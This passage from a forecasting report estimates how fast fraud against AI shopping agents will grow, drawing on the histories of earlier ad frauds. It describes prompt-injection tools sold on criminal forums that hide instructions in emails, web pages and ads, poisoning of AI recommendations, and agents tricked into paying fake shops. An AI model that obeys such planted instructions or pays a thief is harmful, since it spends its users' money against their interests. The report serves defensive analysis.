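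Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly because Google's software began to enforce it. A large shop could enforce agent identity in a similar way by accepting only signed agents, but it would lose orders from unsigned ones. Agents would benefit more from a reliable list of real shops and their web addresses, which they could check before paying. In Zscaler's test, no model accepted a fake site when the real one was also available, so even a simple list might prevent many mistakes.

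Smart pricing reduced what dishonest publishers earned without anyone having to identify each false click, and none of these schemes works that way. A marketplace could try something similar by lowering the rank of sellers with unusually high return rates on orders placed by agents. This could catch a false specification that every text filter had missed, because buyers would return products that lacked the promised features. It would take weeks to work, and a dishonest seller could open a new account in the meantime. It would also miss a seller whose coffee machine is merely overpriced, since most buyers would keep it.

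## How fast the market is likely to grow

The histories of click fraud, cookie stuffing and fake audiences are the better starting point for estimating how quickly fraud against agents will grow. The defences built for agents are less informative because most were still new or little used in December 2026. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster first looks at how long similar past cases took, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. Starting instead with a vivid story about hijacked agents makes it easy to forget how slowly criminal trades have usually developed.

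### How long the earlier frauds took

| Stage | Click fraud | Cookie stuffing | Fake audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A payable event at scale | 1998, or 2003 for small publishers | Between 1996 and 2006 | About 2009 |
| 2. First abuse for profit | Between 2003 and 2006 | Between 2002 and 2006 | By 2011 |
| 3. Tools or services on sale | By 2007 | Unknown | By 2016 |
| 4. Divided labour and large, repeatable income | Between 2007 and 2011 | 2007, for income only | Between 2011 and 2016 |
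| 5. Structural defence | By 2006 | None | 2017 |
| 5. Conviction or sentence | 2016 | 2013 | 2021 |

Subtracting the dates gives the lags in years. Each range runs from the shortest lag the dates allow to the longest.

| Interval | Click fraud | Cookie stuffing | Fake audiences | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payable event to first abuse | 0–8 | 0–10 | 0–2 | 0–10 |
| First abuse to industrialisation | 1–8 | 1–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
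| Payable event to industrialisation | 4–13 | 1–11 | 2–7 | 1–13 |
| Industrialisation to conviction or sentence | 5–9 | 6 | 5–10 | 5–10 |

Much of the width of these ranges comes from uncertain dates, so an average would hide how little is known. The second row is the most useful for forecasting the agent market because it starts from an event that forecasters can look for now. Stage three is missing because only its latest possible dates are known.

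Convictions were rare as well as slow. Kotila, Cuevas Rumin and Dhar (2016), in *Compendium of ad fraud knowledge for media investors*, found only a few prosecutions for advertising fraud. Their two examples were the eBay affiliates and a man sentenced in the United States for click fraud, presumably Tsastsin.

### Why three cases are a weak guide

Three cases are very few, and they are related. The people who faked audiences could use botnets and front companies already created for click fraud, so their speed is not independent evidence of how fast such markets grow.

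All three cases are also on the list because they became large. A fraud that attracted a few attempts and then died out leaves no indictment or botnet study. If there was one such failure for every success, a new fraud would have only a 50% chance of industrialising, and the lags would apply only if it did.

The launch of a payment system is usually on record, but a large operation may run for years before anyone finds it, so lags measured from the payable event are probably too long. Lags measured from the first abuse could be too long or too short, because the public record may date both events too late.

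The lags in these three frauds are a much better guide to steering and commission diversion than to payment theft. In all three, money moved automatically and the payer had trouble seeing what it was paying for. Steering and commission diversion work in much the same way, but payment theft does not as long as a person approves each order.

### The case for faster growth

People who attack agents can already rent much of what they need, whereas early click fraudsters had to wait for somebody to build botnets and resale networks. Some of what they can rent is designed for use against AI. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covered the findings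 on 30 July, so criminals were selling these tools before Meta released Muse.

Proofpoint's published examples try to steal files and passwords, so they aren't evidence that payment theft has reached the third stage. But a buyer could use the web page generator for a different purpose. Proofpoint also found criminals planning to put hidden instructions in online advertisements. An agent might load one of these ads while reading an honest shop's page, so the thief wouldn't have to wait for agents to visit a malicious page.

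Advertisements might still be a poor way to reach agents, because most views would go to people. At the illustrative price of $5 per thousand views, reaching a million agents would cost $5,000 if every view came from an agent, but $500,000 if agents accounted for one view in 100. The thief in the gift card example earned $8,000 from a million agent visits.

AI also lowers attackers' other costs, and sometimes they do not pay for the AI itself. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that criminals are selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in July a seller advertised a service called MessiahGPT as able to write malware. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that since January 2026 criminals have posted more offers to hire or partner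 with people who can use AI for them.

AI-assisted attacks on computer systems rose sharply from September 2026, which shows how quickly criminals adopt AI when it is profitable. But criminals have long broken into badly maintained computers and have established ways to make money from it. They would have to develop more new methods to attack shopping agents.

The case for fast growth is even stronger for steering, because exposure did not stop the trade. Three months after CCTV's test of the imaginary wristband, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the business had continued and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Sellers had stopped talking about influencing a model's answers and instead used phrases such as "source management". They test their work by asking an AI the same questions before and after, and consider the job done when the brand appears.

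Steering can also be very cheap. 新浪网's *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (2026) reports that one tool costs 39.9 yuan, or about $6, but it is a self-published post and so a weak source.

The number of agents is growing quickly. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that the share of searches coming from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, Reuters reports. Unlike most companies that publish such figures, John Lewis does not sell fraud protection, so it has less reason to exaggerate the growth.

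Taken together, these points could plausibly halve the lag between first abuse and industrialisation, from a maximum of eight years to four.

### The case for slower growth

The best argument against rapid growth is that criminals can already steal from people. Proofpoint's researchers speculate that this is why attackers have been slower to turn to AI systems than many security leaders expected. Sophos likewise finds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI for deception.

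Payment theft also succeeds only if the agent can pay without asking for approval, the trick works on the model, and the payment is not reversed after a dispute. If each of these conditions halved the thief's income, only an eighth would remain, which the thief would compare with what the same effort could earn by stealing from people directly.

Defenders are still making it harder to profit from manipulating AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (October 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting and deleting third-party agents that acted inside customers' accounts. Newer models also resist planted commands better than older ones, and card payments can often be reversed.

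The case against rapid growth in payment theft is strong, but much of it depends on decisions companies could reverse. OpenAI, for example, already expects to let users delegate purchases within limits. The case hardly applies to steering, where a genuine seller receives an ordinary payment and the buyer seldom complains.

### A forecast that nobody could check

In 2016 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) published a projection of advertising fraud in 2025, written with Kotila and colleagues. They expected advertisers to spend $400 billion to $500 billion on digital media that year. They assumed that fraud would take a constant share of the market, which gave losses of about $50 billion at 10% and $140 billion to $150 billion at 30%. WFA (2016) announced that fraud was likely to pass $50 billion "on current trends", which would make it second only to the drugs trade as a source of income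 for organised crime.

The calculation contains no estimate of how fraud itself would develop. The market grows, and fraud grows with it by assumption.

Even estimates of the starting point differed, with the highest more than six times the lowest. The WFA's two shares implied losses of $15 billion and $45 billion in 2016, while White Ops and the US advertisers' association estimated $7.2 billion. Axios' *Almost 20% of digital ad spending could be wasted* (2017) reported another estimate of $12.48 billion. The estimates also used different figures for the market's size, which was $150 billion according to Kotila and colleagues and $66 billion according to Axios.

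Kotila and colleagues nevertheless considered their approach conservative and thought $50 billion might soon look like "an impossibly low figure". The next forecasts from White Ops and the advertisers' association fell to $5.8 billion for 2019. The WFA's lower projection implies about $27 billion for that year, assuming the market grew by the same dollar amount each year.

This does not prove the WFA wrong, because the two series count different things and the projection assumed that the industry would not greatly improve its defences. More fundamentally, advertisers have no agreed way to measure the fraudulent share, so nobody can establish whether the projection came true.

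Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with shopping agents. Forter's count of agent orders over the Thanksgiving period grew 197-fold in a year. Another year of that growth would raise agents' share of Black Friday spending from 0.2% to 39%. If agents instead started at one order in 6,150, it would raise their share of orders to about one in 31, or 3%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting figure.

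### The forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates and cover only events that become public after 5 December 2026. Money that an agent pays to a fake shop counts as payment theft if no person approved the order, because a bank could seldom tell whether planted text or an ordinary fake page deceived the agent.

| Attack | Test | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
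| Steering | A regulator or court outside China penalises a business for selling false content meant to influence AI recommendations | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Steering | A court, a regulator or published accounts show that an operation took over $10 million by steering AI with false content | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Commission diversion | A court, regulator or affiliate network confirms that someone took unearned commissions on agents' orders | 10% | 25% | 55% |
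| Commission diversion | The same kind of evidence shows one operation taking over $10 million | Under 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Payment theft | A bank, payment company, police force or court confirms that a real customer's agent paid a thief | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Payment theft | The same kind of evidence shows one operation taking over $10 million | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| Payment theft | A court convicts someone of it | 1% | 3% | 10% |

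### How the steering estimates were reached

The enforcement test excludes China because regulators there have already acted. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for inventing rankings in bulk. The fine came about seven months after the CCTV broadcast. It may not have been the first, since DoNews' *深圳一GEO服务商因编造虚假排名被罚5万元* (2026), a brief labeled as AI-generated, mentions a similar case in Beijing.

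Such cases need not be difficult to bring. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, by the competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026), explains that a Chinese regulator can punish an invented ranking without proving that an AI repeated it or that any shopper believed it. Regulators elsewhere also have rules against false advertising, though they may have other priorities. If the chance of a case is 35% each year, the chance of at least one is 35% by the end of 2027, 58% by the end of 2028 and 82% by the end of 2030. The yearly figure is a judgement based mainly on how soon China acted.

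A penalty would not show that steering was under control. 陈 and 朱 point out that a firm can mislead an AI by selecting and repeating claims that are not clearly false individually, and that the law on this is much less settled. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that China's voluntary standards for GEO cover manipulation as well as vendor contracts and pricing. Sellers can ignore voluntary standards, but the rules on contracts and pricing suggest that GEO is an established business.

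The $10 million estimate starts from the lag between first abuse and industrialisation, which ranges from zero to eight years. The first known abuse was in October 2025, so by December 2026, 14 of the maximum 96 months had passed and 82 remained. Steering is already sold openly, which is a good reason to use the faster case and halve the remainder to 41 months. If a large operation is equally likely to emerge in any of those months, the chance that one exists is 32% by the end of 2027 and 61% by the end of 2028. The chance would reach 100% before the end of 2030, which is too confident, so a 95% cap is more sensible.

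Outsiders would still have to find out about the operation. A marketing firm may publish its income, but it is very unlikely to admit that the content was false. If we assume that proof emerges 60% of the time, the estimates are 19%, 37% and 57%.

A criminal conviction would be a less useful test for steering, because a court could easily convict someone of using AI to write lies without anyone having written lies to steer an agent. The 新浪网 post, for example, mentions a Shanghai police case over smears of a carmaker that people had produced with AI.

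### How the commission estimates were reached

eBay sued its affiliates in 2008, two to six years after the cookie stuffing began. If somebody starts taking commissions on agents' orders in January 2027 and the case takes equally long to surface, the chance of a public case is zero by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030.

More people now look for affiliate fraud. In the Honey affair, an outside investigator published first, and three networks acted about a year later. If something similar has a 25% chance of happening with agents each year, the cumulative chance is 25% after one year, 44% after two and 68% after four. Weighting this pattern and the eBay pattern equally gives 13%, 22% and 59%. The jump after 2028 exists only because the eBay pattern has a two-year minimum, so the table smooths it.

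A fraudster is unlikely to make $10 million from commissions soon, because commissions are too small. At a 5% rate, the fraudster would need credit for $200 million of purchases. If that were 1% of what agents bought, agents would have to buy $20 billion of goods in a year, or about $55 million a day. That is two to 11 times the rough estimates of what agents bought in the United States on Black Friday 2026.

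| Condition | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents buy enough | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| One operation then takes enough of the commissions | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Somebody documents it in time | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| All of these | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |

The percentages for each condition are judgements. The second row would be far too low if an agent's developer started claiming commissions that other people had earned.

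### How the payment theft estimates were reached

A first confirmed loss is likely fairly soon. Fake shops were already appearing in AI answers in 2026, and when Zscaler tested an agent on 26 models, it paid for a worthless licence on four of them. The main obstacle is proving that a loss occurred, but banks want rules that would make agents' payments visible, and almost any newspaper would be interested in a real victim. If the chance of a first confirmed loss is 40% each year, the chance that it happens is 40% within one year, 64% within two and 87% within four.

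Stealing on a large scale is much harder, especially with hidden instructions. Taking $10 million in $40 gift cards would require 250,000 thefts. If 10% of agents could pay unaided and 0.5% of those obeyed the hidden instructions, as in the earlier example, that would take 500 million visits. A fake shop that deceived 11% of agents, half of which could pay unaided, would need only about 4.5 million visits. If anyone takes $10 million from agents by 2030, they will probably do it mostly with fake shops.

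| Condition | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major product lets agents choose and buy without approval of each order | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| One operation then takes $10 million | 6% | 19% | 44% |
| Somebody documents it in time | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| All of these | 1% | 8% | 24% |

The second row assumes that the first profitable theft happens in mid-2027 and spreads the chance of industrialisation evenly over the following eight years. The result is very sensitive to the lag between the two. If the lag were at most four years, as in the faster case, the estimate for 2030 would rise from 24% to 47%. The other rows are judgements.

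Convictions should take much longer. Dunning pleaded guilty about seven years after the start of the scheme he admitted to, a jury convicted Zhukov nearly seven years after his began, and Tsastsin received a sentence after about nine. At that pace, a theft that began in 2027 would lead to a conviction or sentence between 2034 and 2036. These cases alone suggest almost no chance of a conviction by 2030, but a careless thief could plead guilty quickly to a small local offence. Allowing a 1% chance in 2027, 2% in 2028 and 4% in each of the next two years gives a total of about 11%.

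### What should change these estimates

Google expects attacks on agents to grow in scale and sophistication "in the near future". That may well be right, but the prediction has no date or number that forecasters can compare with later events. The observations below include dates or numbers for this purpose, and the table shows how far each estimate should move where the calculations above allow it.

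| Observation | Estimate to change |
|---|---|
| Every leading product still asks for approval of each order at the end of 2028 | Payment theft above $10 million by the end of 2030: from 24% to about 6% |
| A leading product drops that approval in early 2027 | The same estimate: from 24% to about 26% |
| No regulator outside China has acted against steering by the end of 2028 | Chance of a case in the following two years: from 58% to about 36% |
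| Affiliate networks begin to label agents' orders | First commission case by the end of 2028: from 25% to about 45% |
| Criminals sell a tool for making agents pay, at a stable price and to repeat customers | Payment theft: up, because the third stage would have arrived |
| Agent orders grow tenfold and banks that track them still report no thefts | Payment theft: down at every date |
| A GEO firm's accounts or a court file reveal millions in income from false content | Steering above $10 million: sharply up |

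The 6% in the top row assumes a 50% chance that approval then disappears before the end of 2030, and that the first profitable theft happens in mid-2029. Dropping approval early changes the estimate much less, because that is already the likely outcome in the forecast.

Researchers can also repeat the web search by Khodayari and colleagues, who found promotional instructions on 35 hosts in October 2025. Comments and other user posts supplied only 1.8% of the instructions in Common Crawl. The new search would have to use the same phrases on a similar number of pages. A rise to several hundred hosts would support a higher estimate for steering, and a much larger share from user posts would suggest that outsiders had started planting text on other people's shops. But a fall could just mean that sellers had moved from commands to persuasion, which a phrase search cannot find.
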